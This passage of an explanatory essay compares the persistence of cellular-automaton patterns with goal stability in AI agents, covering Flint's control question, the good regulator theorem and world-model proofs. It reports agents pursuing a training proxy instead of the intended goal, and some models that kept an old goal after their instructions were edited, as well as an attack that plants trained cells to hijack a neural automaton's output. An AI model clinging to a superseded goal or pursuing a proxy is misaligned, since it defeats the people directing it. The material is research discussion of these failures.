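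Some long-run failures don't involve a change of goal. In the simulated vending-machine business described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. An agent in that state has lost its competence, like a glider that has broken up. For changes of goal, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several proposed measures of goal persistence and drift, and calls them early and non-standardised.

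### Planted cells

Cellular automata can also remain intact but produce the wrong result. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), Randazzo, Mordvintsev, Niklasson and Levin trained cells to take over automata run by other cells.

The experimenters first targeted a neural cellular automaton that recognises handwritten digits. Its cells are laid out in the shape of a digit, and each has access only to its own state and its neighbours' states. The cells exchange information until they all output the same label for the digit they form. The experimenters left the automaton's rule unchanged but planted cells with a different rule, trained to make the whole group output "eight".

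The attack took as few as 2,000 training steps to learn, about a hundredth of what the original automaton had needed. The experimenters trained it with 10% of the cells planted, but 1% was often enough. The other cells still communicated and reached agreement as before, but they agreed on the wrong answer. When the experimenters removed the planted cells, most of the digits returned to the right answer.

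The automaton that grows a lizard was much harder to take over. With 10% of the cells planted, an attack meant to remove the tail sometimes succeeded, sometimes only shortened the tail and sometimes made the whole pattern unstable. An attempt to turn the lizard red had no effect at 10%. At 60% it worked for a while, but the pattern became very unstable when the automaton ran longer than in training.

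A different attack on the lizard worked better. Randazzo and colleagues trained a matrix *A* that multiplies the list of 16 numbers in every living cell at every step. The lizard then lost its tail but otherwise stayed largely intact. They could adjust the strength of the attack by using

$$A_k = kA + (1-k)I,$$

where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing. At *k* = 1 the tail disappeared, and at *k* = 0 the lizard was normal. Slightly negative values made the tail longer, while more extreme ones made the lizard grow without limit.

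Like activation steering in a language model, this change continues for as long as the attack lasts. When the experimenters stopped the attack, the lizard grew its tail back, and they found no attack of this kind whose effect outlasted it. The lizard was therefore much better at recovering after a disturbance than at resisting one while it continued.

Randazzo and colleagues suspect that the digit automaton is easier to mislead than the lizard because its cells must always be ready to change their classification, while the lizard's cells never need to form anything else. If someone redraws a 1 as a 7, the surroundings of the cells at the bottom stay the same, so those cells have to rely on signals from the others.

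Language-model agents face a similar trade-off. Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's assigned goal after 15 rounds by editing its original instructions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. If we measured only how well a goal persists, the models that kept the old goal would look best. A useful agent has to change course in response to some messages and not others, and a test with random noise can't show whether it tells them apart.

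### Whether better tests would remove the difference

Perhaps patterns and agents seem so different in this respect only because researchers have tested them differently. People can attack an automaton with correlated, persistent disturbances chosen to do harm, as the planted cells show. Life enthusiasts search for the one glider path that destroys a still life, and Hamon's creatures faced moving obstacles absent from their training. Conversely, researchers have added random noise to the weights and activations of language models.

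Cellular automata and trained networks look more similar when we compare them under the same kind of disturbance. Random damage often does little to a large network or to a block on a big board, while a small change in the right place can be disastrous for either. On this view, the contrast between random noise on grids and structured shift in deployment comes from which tests researchers usually run, and they could remove it by running the missing ones.

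A glider can't fail the way the agent that ran past the coin did. That failure requires an intended goal, a proxy that coincided with it in training, and a new situation in which pursuing the proxy no longer achieves the goal. Nobody trained the glider, so it has no familiar situations for a new one to differ from. Live cells in its path carry no information for it to misinterpret, and since it has no right goal, it can't competently pursue a wrong one.

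This objection is sound for gliders and most hand-built patterns, but not for every automaton. Training made the digit-classifying automaton's answer depend on the digit's shape, and the pole-balancing automaton responds to measurements in much the same way. An experimenter could train an automaton to steer towards food that is always on the right, and then move the food. Abdel Sadek's argument about rare levels applies to anything that chooses actions and earns rewards, whether or not it is made of cells in a grid.

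The deeper difference is therefore between systems trained to respond to inputs, which include language models and some automata, and patterns that nobody trained to do so. Even so, better tests would help more with the digit automaton than with a language-model agent. The automaton has ten possible answers, and its designers can list many of the ways a digit might change. A language-model agent can receive any text, and Voroshilov's results suggest that its failures depend on details of the place where it works.

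A result about random damage to a pattern may still help support a claim about random damage to an agent, such as faults in memory chips or rounding errors, but it gives little reason to expect the agent to resist repeated pressure from an impatient manager.

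## Fixed rules and a changing world

Deployed AI agents may face such different disturbances because their environments work differently. A cellular automaton's rule is known, the same everywhere and unchanging, while an AI agent's users, tools and tasks keep changing, and nobody has a full description of them. If this contrast holds, cellular-automaton patterns persist because of a stability that AI agents can't rely on, and the fourth premise of most transfer claims is false.

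In a thought experiment, Alex Flint asks how much intelligence a pattern would need in a world whose rule is fixed and known.

### The control question

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway’s Game of Life*, imagines a Life grid with 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. We choose the state of every cell in one corner, a square with sides of 10²⁰ cells. All the other cells start at random, and we can't see them when we choose. Flint asks whether we can set up the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

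A glider needs about 4 × 10³⁰ steps to cross the grid diagonally, so there is time for more than 10²⁹ crossings. The obstacle is the corner's size, since it contains only one cell in every 10²⁰. We can set the corner in 2^(10⁴⁰) ways, and for a given arrangement of the cells outside it, each setting leads to one final state. We can therefore reach at most 2^(10⁴⁰) of the grid's 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states, so the target has to be simple and we have to accept an approximate likeness.

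One possible solution is an AI built out of Life cells that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses about them and acts. Flint suspects that every solution works this way. Under this "AI hypothesis", any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action recognisably like an AI's. The hypothesis covers only patterns that could arrange the region into any simple shape, which excludes events such as supernovas that merely affect a huge region.

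Richard Kennaway replied with a short proof that the original task is impossible. If the opposite corner contains a copy of the pattern in our corner, rotated 180 degrees, and the rest of the grid is empty, then the whole grid looks the same after a half-turn. Life's rule is the same in all directions, so the grid keeps this symmetry forever and can never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Charlie Steiner pointed out that the rest of the grid could also contain a rival trying to draw a frowning face.

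Flint therefore amended the question to require success for at least 99% of the possible outsides. That is enough to exclude rivals, because they are extraordinarily rare. Oscar Cunningham gave a rough way to see this. A particular arrangement of *n* cells has a chance of 1/2ⁿ of appearing at any given place, so we expect to find a copy somewhere among *A* random cells if

$$n < \log_2 A.$$

For 10⁶⁰ cells the limit is about 199, which is enough for anything that fits in a 14-by-14 box but almost certainly not enough for an AI. Cunningham assumed a larger grid and got 20 by 20.

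The random cells settle into "ash", Life enthusiasts' term for the small still lifes and oscillators that remain. The amended question is whether a pattern can clear away nearly all the ash and draw a face in the empty space.

### Whether a fixed program would do

A reader called Gurkenglas thought it might, if someone could build a wall in Life that protects whatever is behind it. The pattern would wall off its territory and wait 10⁴⁰ steps for the outside to settle. It would then flood the outside with gliders, which should disrupt it but leave it simpler in the long run, and repeat this 10¹⁰ times. Finally, it would identify each remaining object and take it apart. Gurkenglas described this as "a bundle of programmed responses", closer to the AI in a video game than to general intelligence.

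The waiting takes about 10⁵⁰ steps, well within the limit. Identifying the objects is harder because, as Cunningham objected, a sensor that hits something unexpected creates more debris.

Another reader, itaibn, made a more general argument by distinguishing the intelligence a pattern needs while running from the intelligence its designers need. Random starting cells lead to much the same ash everywhere, so a method that clears one region should clear the next. Finding that method might take great ingenuity, but the designers could then build it into the pattern.

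Flint answered that matter in our own universe is also spread out fairly evenly, yet it seems that only something like an AI could start small and rearrange the cosmos. Flint asked what makes our universe different if a simpler machine can do this in Life. According to itaibn, Life's ash has no structure between small debris and large-scale sameness, while our universe is even only at the very largest scale. Below that scale, it contains stars, planets and raindrops, which call for different responses.

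This explanation is enough to weaken the AI hypothesis, though it doesn't refute it, because nobody has shown that a built-in method works.

The disagreement is also partly about terminology. A machine that fires a glider, checks what comes back and fires again is sensing and acting in a minimal way. Flint was willing to group trees and bacteria with humans and future AIs because they all start small and reshape their surroundings. Richard Ngo objected that this stretches "AI" far beyond its usual meaning.

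Vanessa Kosoy proposed a stricter test. Because Life's rule and the statistics of the starting cells are simple and known beforehand, a pattern that solves the control question need not be an AI. An AI would also have to learn the automaton's rule or discover regularities in the starting state. Kosoy suggested filling the grid from something like the Solomonoff prior, which in effect runs a randomly chosen program, with shorter programs more likely to be chosen. The pattern's surroundings would then have structure that its designers didn't know in advance.

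### Clearing the debris

Destroying a known object is easy. PK22 reports that one or two gliders are enough to destroy any still life known to form naturally from random starts. It is harder to find out which objects are there and to destroy them without creating more that need clearing.

In *Life inside the game of life*, a forum thread, itaibn describes firing gliders into a long strip of ash, one at a time along the same line. The gliders gradually cut a narrow trail when fired every 200 or 1,000 steps, but apparently not when fired every 30 or 100. In some runs the trail reached 10,000 cells. At 200-step intervals, it took about 20 gliders to extend the trail by one cell. A trail across Flint's entire grid would take about 4 × 10³³ steps at that rate, which is feasible, but sooner or later the gliders create or meet something that absorbs them.

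Widening the trail was harder. Alternating between two neighbouring lines seemed to work at first, but by January 2015 further trials had shown that it didn't. Cunningham later tried twenty neighbouring lines, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it made. Another reader ran a similar experiment and described the result as a "stalagmite of ash".

A contributor to the thread suggested testing an area before building in it. A small reaction beside each location was meant to send back a glider only if nothing interfered. However, some arrangements of debris would also send back a glider, so the machine would start building in a space that wasn't empty. The method could still be useful to a self-copying machine, which doesn't have to be foolproof. For example, if each machine attempts two copies before it fails, the number of machines grows as long as more than half the attempts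 succeed.

In reply to Flint, Dave Greene reported that experiments up to October 2021 had made a workable cleaner look much more likely. Greene thought such a cleaner might even allow a very slow smiley-face constructor with a success rate above 99%. The problem still appears to be open. A post in *Construction Challenges and Ideas* (NNlk05 and others, 2026) mentions that PK22 was looking that summer for groups of spaceships that clear ash.

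### Whether Life is the wrong automaton

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that an answer for Life would tell us much about our own world, because our physics is reversible. Under a reversible rule, two different states never lead to the same state, so information about the past is never lost.

This makes the control question hopeless, as a count shows. Let the grid have *N* cells, of which we control *M*. The outside can start in 2^(*N*−*M*) ways, and each leads to a different final state. Suppose we accept any picture in which at most 1% of the cells are wrong. There are fewer than 2^(0.081*N*) of these, so the share of outsides for which we succeed is at most

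$$\frac{2^{0.081N}}{2^{N-M}} = 2^{-(0.919N-M)}.$$

Since *M* is a tiny fraction of *N*, this is practically zero, no matter how intelligent the pattern in the corner is. Christiano concluded that succeeding in such a world requires assuming something about the surroundings, such as that they are mostly empty.

This limit doesn't apply to Life, because its rules erase information. A single live cell on an otherwise empty board dies and leaves no trace of where it was. Alex Altair took this as good reason to believe an ash-clearing machine is possible.

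Christiano also noted that Life has no conservation of energy, mass or momentum, on which we rely when we build and defend things. Cunningham suggested an automaton called Critters, which is reversible, and where a self-copying machine would need a supply of material. Christiano mentioned a general recipe for reversible rules, in which the next state depends on the last two. In its simplest form,

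$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) \oplus x_{t-1},$$

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Swapping *x* at *t*+1 with *x* at *t*−1 leaves the equation true, so the same formula runs the grid backwards.

#### Physical universality

Kosoy had a different objection to Life, which drew on the physicist Dominik Janzing's idea of physical universality. An automaton is physically universal if we can carry out any transformation of any finite region by arranging the cells outside it. More exactly, for every finite region and every function *f* on its states, there must be an arrangement of the cells outside it and a time *t* such that, whatever state *x* the region starts in, it is in state *f*(*x*) at time *t*.

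Physical universality requires more than the ability to run any program. A computer built in Life works on gliders that its designer has laid out, but a machine in a physically universal automaton must be able to take in and rearrange whatever it finds, including debris. Luke Schaeffer later constructed a two-dimensional automaton with this property.

In Conway's Game of Life, some finite arrangements of cells can't arise from any earlier state, so no machine can produce them. Ville Salo and Ilkka Törmä also showed that colliding gliders can't build every still life (*29-year-old Conway conjecture settled*). There might also be debris that no machine can remove, since Conway's question of whether there can be a cell that nothing outside can change is still open. A well-designed pattern could therefore fail because of a peculiarity of Life's rule.

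Switching to Schaeffer's automaton wouldn't solve the problem with Flint's question, though. Janzing's definition lets us arrange everything outside a finite region, while in Flint's question we control only a finite region and the outside is random. Schaeffer's automaton is also reversible, so the count above rules out a smiley face there too. The choice of automaton and of what surrounds the pattern can therefore determine the answer, regardless of intelligence.

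### Where an agent's world changes

As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics are as fixed as Life's rule. The regularities that change for an AI agent are at the level where it acts. For example, a different command may send a message after a company replaces its email software, or a particular user may change what they mean by "urgent".

To put this more exactly, let *s* be the complete state of a world and *f* its fixed rule. An agent deals only with some summary of the state, *y* = φ(*s*), and relies on regularities of the form

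$$P(y_{t+1} \mid y_t, a_t),$$

the chance of each outcome given the present situation and the agent's action *a*. These chances depend on how the rest of *s* is arranged, so they can change while *f* stays the same.

The same thing happens in Life. A glider gun is a pattern that sends out gliders at regular intervals, and a neighbouring pattern could depend on them. If debris wrecks the gun, the gliders stop, although every cell still follows Life's rule. Cunningham described the reverse case, in which a gun in the ash fires harmlessly into an eater until a cleaning machine removes the eater and is hit by the gliders. The metapixel is the most extreme of these cases, because moving its eaters changes the rule of the larger grid.

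A fixed rule therefore doesn't distinguish grids from the world of a deployed agent. Flint's random grid differs from that world because its ash is so uniform everywhere. A contributor to *Life inside the game of life* similarly observes that people usually design self-copying machines in Life for empty or uniform surroundings, whereas living things exploit the unevenness of theirs.

Adding other patterns or programs to a grid can make it more varied. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* proposes a world made of computer memory, in which agents are short programs and the instructions never change. Each agent would have to cope with many situations, including games against copies of itself and against a program that predicts what it will do. Designers would know only some situations in advance, so they couldn't build in a response to every one. In *Petri Dish NCA*, each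 automaton's surroundings change because its rivals are still learning.

The remaining difference is how much the designers can know beforehand. Someone building an ash cleaner can study as much ash as they like, but the developers of a language-model agent can't yet study next year's tools, or users who will have adapted their requests to how the agent responds.

### Agents that learn to act in a grid

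In *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues (2026) put agents into grids without telling them the rule. Each agent moves around, counts the live cells in a three-by-three square and can change the middle cell. Its goal is to bring the share of live cells in the whole grid to a target.

For each possible count from zero to nine, the agent learns a probability of making the middle cell live. During training it flips the middle cell, waits a step and counts again. It becomes more likely to make that change in future if the count has moved towards the target, and less likely if the count has moved away. It learns nothing from a flip that has no effect or overshoots. The agent learns which actions tend to help, but not the automaton's rule.

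When cells did not change on their own, the agents learned to add live cells where there were too few and remove them where there were too many, and came close to the target. Bagnoli and colleagues then changed the rule so that any cell without live neighbours flips at each step. Without agents, this grid never settles below 38% live cells. Twenty agents aiming for zero reduced the share only to about 30%.

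In Life the agents failed almost completely. When the target was 1% to 3% live cells, a share Life can reach by itself, a single agent always wiped out every live cell. Several agents kept the grid active while they were learning, but the strategy they learned still led to extinction. When the target was a full grid, the agents learned always to switch cells on, but 20 of them on a 100-by-100 grid raised the share of live cells to only about 6%.

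Ignorance of the rule doesn't fully explain this. A lone live cell in an empty area dies at the next step, so an agent that can set only one cell at a time can't start anything there, even if it knows Life's rule. It also can't learn from trying, because every attempt has the same result.

These experiments show that an agent in a grid may have to find out what its actions do, and that a fixed rule doesn't make this easy. They don't test a changing world, because each agent trains and acts under the same rule. Hamon's experiments came closer, since the creatures met moving obstacles only after training, though the rule for their own cells stayed the same.

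## Whether persisting requires a world model

Bagnoli's agents never learned to predict the automaton, and a glider persists without learning anything. Many AI researchers nevertheless expect a capable agent to have a world model. A world model predicts how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and it may be inside the agent or recoverable from its behaviour. Some definitions are stricter. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also requires the model to estimate what the agent can't observe directly and to update that estimate as new observations arrive.

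If everything that persists needed a world model, gliders would have one, as trained agents would, but no one has found one in a glider. It may be that only some agents need one, in which case results about gliders don't show how well prediction helps those agents persist.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that persistence requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state *S* varies at random, a regulator that responds with an action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. They count the regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

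$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

Suppose the weather is cold or hot equally often, and a regulator can heat or cool a room. Heating on cold days and cooling on hot days keeps the room mild. If the regulator always heats on cold days but tosses a coin to choose on hot days, the room is mild 75% of the time and sweltering 25% of the time, so the entropy of the room's temperature is about 0.81 bits. Shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy, so the coin toss can't be the best policy. Always cooling on hot days reduces the entropy to zero.

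Conant and Ashby's proof generalises this. In any given state of the system, all the actions that an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome, since otherwise it could lower the entropy by favouring one of them. The regulator could still choose at random between equivalent actions, but they regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, each state of the system leads to exactly one action:

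$$R = h(S).$$

They call such a regulator a model of the system because the mapping *h* takes each state of the system to the regulator's action. They acknowledge that a regulator can be equally successful without being a model, but only if it is unnecessarily complex.

#### Why the theorem proves less than its title

The mapping *h* can send every state to the same action, so a regulator that always does the same thing can qualify as a model of its system, as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out. Wentworth (2021) notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copies the system's state also qualifies. The copying regulator doesn't have to work anything out, because the proof assumes it already has perfect information about that state.

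A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. A thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F (177°C) makes the temperature very predictable, but the room is far too hot to live in.

Richard Kennaway raised a different objection in the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. He argued that an ordinary thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome *Z*, and gets no direct information about the weather. Others replied that one can split the process into short time steps, so that the temperature at one step affects the action at the next. Kennaway wasn't persuaded and pointed to a precision temperature controller that senses only the temperature it controls and shows no sign of containing a model.

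Despite these objections, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) still summarises the theorem as requiring every good regulator to contain a good approximation of its system.

Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator makes the best possible decisions and receives its information in two parts. It stores only as much information from the first part as it needs to make those decisions. The second part then determines which of many tasks it faces. If any two different conclusions from the first part would call for different decisions in at least one of these tasks, the regulator must store the equivalent of the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states.

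A glider doesn't meet these conditions. No later input gives it a new task, so it doesn't need to store information for one.

### Models that an observer ascribes

Artificial life researchers have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) resolve the conflict by redefining "model" to mean beliefs that an observer can consistently ascribe to the agent.

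The agent has a state *x* and its environment has a state *y*. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, the environment responds, and the resulting sensor input helps determine the agent's next state. The observer chooses a "good set" *G* of combined states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty "regulating set" *R* that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. (*R* no longer stands for an action here.)

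The observer can then define

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\},$$

which lists the environment states that can accompany the agent's state *x* within the regulating set. When the agent is in state *x*, the observer treats it as believing that the environment is in one of these states.

The agent's beliefs must also update consistently. Suppose a person knows only that the environment is somewhere in ψ(*x*), takes the agent's action and receives the same sensor input. The agent's next belief must include every environment state that this person could not rule out. It may include others too, since Virgo and colleagues permit forgetting. They prove that the ascribed beliefs update consistently if and only if the combined system never leaves *R*, so every good regulator has a model in their sense.

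For some regulators, the world model is trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief ascribed to it never changes, however complicated the room. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with each clue, and success depends on those changes. Virgo and colleagues place many agents from artificial life between these extremes.

#### What a glider would believe

This theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, so it can be applied to Life. We can treat a glider as the agent, with a boundary that moves with it. An intact glider has 16 possible states, one for each combination of the four stages of its cycle and the four diagonal directions. A seventeenth state can represent a glider that has broken up. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might consist of all the states in which the system still exists, which for the glider are the 16 intact states.

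If the regulating set contains only boards on which the glider is alone, the belief ascribed to the glider is that the rest of the board is empty. That belief never changes, so it is as trivial as the doorstop's.

A larger regulating set could include every board on which the glider will survive indefinitely. The ascribed belief would then be roughly "nothing out there will destroy me", and it would change a little if debris turned the glider onto a new path. But 16 states allow at most 16 different beliefs, or four bits of information, about a board of any size. A glider about to hit something fatal can be in the same state as one flying through empty space, so the ascribed belief is true only because the observer has left out the boards on which it would be false.

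The eater does slightly better. Suppose the agent is its seven usual live cells and the regulating set is the successive states of the grid in the collision drawn earlier. One of the seven cells is missing at step 4 and at no other step in that run, so the belief ascribed to the damaged eater gives the exact position of every piece of debris. At the next step the cell returns, and the belief becomes vague again. This requires the observer to count an eater with a missing cell as still existing.

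Hamon's Lenia creatures are arguably less trivial still. A collision deforms the creature, and until it recovers, its shape carries information about where the obstacle was. An observer could ascribe a corresponding belief to it during that time. But nothing in the creature predicts what would happen if it turned left instead of right.

The theorem's definition of "model" is broad enough to cover doorstops, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a useful model in every persistent thing. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model. The theorem is still useful for comparing agents by how much the ascribed beliefs depend on the agent's state and how much the agent relies on them. By that standard, a glider and a detective differ enormously, but only in degree.

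### What an agent with many goals must know

An agent that can achieve many different goals needs more than a trivial model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

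The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal is a list of subgoals to complete in order, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the living room, and then returning to a charging station. A goal can also consist of several alternative lists, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals in the longest list.

The agent needn't be perfect, but it must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

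$$\Pr(\text{agent succeeds}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\Pr(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. This has to hold for every goal up to depth *n*. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability *P*, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

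The guaranteed maximum error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it satisfies the bound for deep enough goals.

#### A door with two states

Suppose a robot faces a door that is either open or shut. Pushing opens a shut door 70% of the time and has no effect on an open one. Pulling always shuts an open door and has no effect on a shut one. We don't know the 70% figure and want to find it from the robot's choices.

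Starting with the door open, we give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- push once, and then have at most *k* of ten attempts to push the shut door open succeed;
- pull once, and then have more than *k* of the ten attempts succeed.

The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its first action shows which result is more likely according to its policy. We repeat the question with increasing *k*.

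| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Pull |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Pull |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Push |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Push |

A perfect robot switches from pulling to pushing at *k* = 7. Richens and colleagues' estimate is the switching point minus a half, divided by the number of attempts, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65.

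A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely result if that result is at least half as likely as the other. The first *k* at which it chooses to push could therefore be 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. With 100 attempts, a perfect robot would give an estimate of 0.695, and a robot with δ = 0.5 would give one between 0.675 and 0.715. The goal has two subgoals for each attempt, one for pushing the shut door and one for the result, plus a single subgoal for the first action. Its depth is therefore 21 with ten attempts and 201 with 100.

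Agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. To have the door open at the next moment, the robot needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling. It would make the same choice if pushing worked only 10% of the time, as long as pulling worked less often. Richens and colleagues prove in general that an agent can be perfect at immediate goals even if no useful bounds on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes can be inferred from its choices.

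Their main result concerns the information in an agent's policy, which is the complete set of choices it would make. It doesn't show that the agent consults a model or uses one to plan.

#### Hidden states and untested knowledge

That proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. Oddly, the result applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent whose observations never changed could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the world.

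*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average. It shows that if the agent sees only part of its environment, it must remember whatever it needs to predict the results it is tested on. Nayebi also says that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depends on the difference.

Another result is closer to deployment shift. Richens and Everitt proved, in earlier work described in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. According to Richens and colleagues, performing well across such changes takes strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in an unchanging environment.

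### Why these proofs don't apply to a glider

Richens and colleagues' method gives an agent different goals and records its first action for each. A glider takes no goals as input, so there are no goals to vary. We could call "remain a glider" its goal, but a single goal reveals little about an agent's world model. If the robot's only goal is for the door to be open eventually, it can keep pushing and will succeed with certainty, whether each push works 70% of the time or 1%.

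Life also violates the theorem's assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other. An empty board stays empty, and a glider that has broken up can't try again. The proof needs repeated attempts, but an agent often has only one chance to survive. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a glider has a world model, or that it lacks one.

A language-model agent is closer to the agents in the theorem because it takes its goals as text. It still differs from them because its tools and users change, and because it may do well on some goals but fail completely on others of the same depth.

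A glider's lack of a world model affects some transfer claims more than others. If an agent keeps to its task because something restores damaged parts of its record, we can still compare it to a glider despite that lack. But if the agent keeps to its task by predicting that one route will fail and choosing another, a glider has no equivalent mechanism, so we can't use the number of collisions gliders survive to predict how well the agent will replan.

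### World models in trained networks

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, on agents that had each learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. With goal depths of up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the method can work even when the regret bound doesn't hold. But Richens and colleagues built the agents to plan with a learned model, so the test doesn't show that networks develop one on their own.

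Early evidence that trained neural networks form world models came from board games. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a smaller network, called a probe, to work out the position from the model's activations, and it got most of the board right. When they altered the activations to change the colour of a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

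Richens and colleagues point out that when a world model is found with a probe, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe, or partly in both. Altering the activations helps settle this by showing that the network uses the information. But a record of the current board is not enough to be a world model in their sense, which must also predict what actions will do.

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, through reinforcement learning without a built-in world model. Its activations contained plans for where it would move and push the boxes, and altering those plans changed its behaviour. The network somewhat resembles a neural cellular automaton because it keeps a list of numbers for each square and repeatedly updates them, mostly using information from nearby squares.

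Other tests have found serious gaps in the world models of trained networks. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The language models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that don't exist, and they handled detours badly. In a 2025 study, Vafa and others trained a network to predict planetary orbits, which it did accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

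These gaps fit the limit Nayebi describes. Ordinary taxi journeys don't test whether a model has learned which streets it could use in a detour, and a network can predict a planet's next position without representing the force on it. Trained networks can therefore have far richer world models than gliders, but those models may be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where an agent most needs them.

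### A chess player made of gliders

Cellular automata can contain rich models too. In the 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a Life grid containing a computer that plays chess against itself. Such a machine is possible in principle because Life can carry out any computation.

Someone who knew only Life's rule could predict the chess machine's next move by updating an enormous number of cells. Dennett argued that someone who recognised it as a chess player could predict the move with far less work, by looking for a good move. Virgo and colleagues' idea of ascribed beliefs builds on Dennett's work on when it makes sense to treat something as an agent.

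The chess machine has a substantial world model by almost any standard. Some of its cells encode the position, and its program computes what position would follow each possible move and how the opponent might reply. An observer could ascribe beliefs to it that change throughout the game. The gliders, eaters and Lenia creatures that people have studied lack such a rich model, but this isn't true of cellular automata in general.

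But the machine's model covers only chess. It may prepare for a surprising sacrifice, but it can't represent a stray glider approaching its own circuits. If the machine relies on blocks or eaters, a single misplaced cell could destroy one of them, disrupt the streams of gliders that carry the calculations and eventually wreck the whole machine.

A system can also withstand damage without predicting it. Gács and Reif's three-dimensional automaton could run the same chess program despite random faults, because it corrects errors by majority vote among copies of the computation, which doesn't require a model of where the next error will occur.

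Voting fails if a single event damages most of the copies at once. A model of the grid could help in that case. Cunningham's self-repairing wall has to collapse in the same way every time, but a machine that could identify what had hit it might use a different repair for each collision. It would need to examine the debris without creating more, which is the same difficulty that ash-clearing patterns face.

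## Whether self-maintenance without a model is evidence of a stable goal

A glider lasts without a world model, and an automaton can correct errors by majority vote without predicting them. One might conclude from such cases that stable goals are easy to come by. Step by step, the argument goes:

1. Some patterns return to their form after a disturbance, and they do it without a world model.
2. Returning to a state despite disturbances is what having a goal consists in.
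3. So a stable goal needs no world model, and stable goals may be common.
4. So trained agents may have stable goals too.

The word "may" makes the conclusions too easy to accept. A trained agent may have a stable goal regardless of how gliders behave, so the argument is useful only if it gives us reason to think such a goal is more likely. The word "common" also needs more support than a few examples, since small changes break most small patterns in the Game of Life.

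### Creatures that turn away from blind spots

Some of the best evidence that patterns recover comes from Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*. They put Lenia creatures on grids with hidden regions, from which no information reaches the surrounding cells. The weighted average that each cell takes of its surroundings leaves out the hidden cells and rescales the rest:

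$$U = \frac{K * \big(A\,(1-B)\big)}{K * (1-B)}.$$

*A* is the state of the grid, *K* is the kernel, and *B* is 1 in hidden regions and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a quarter of a cell's kernel falls on a hidden region and the visible cells contribute 0.15. Dividing by 0.75, the visible share of the kernel, gives 0.20, so the cell updates as if the hidden part had the same average as the visible part. Hiding a region this way changes the calculation but not the cells' values, so it is a rule perturbation confined to part of the grid.

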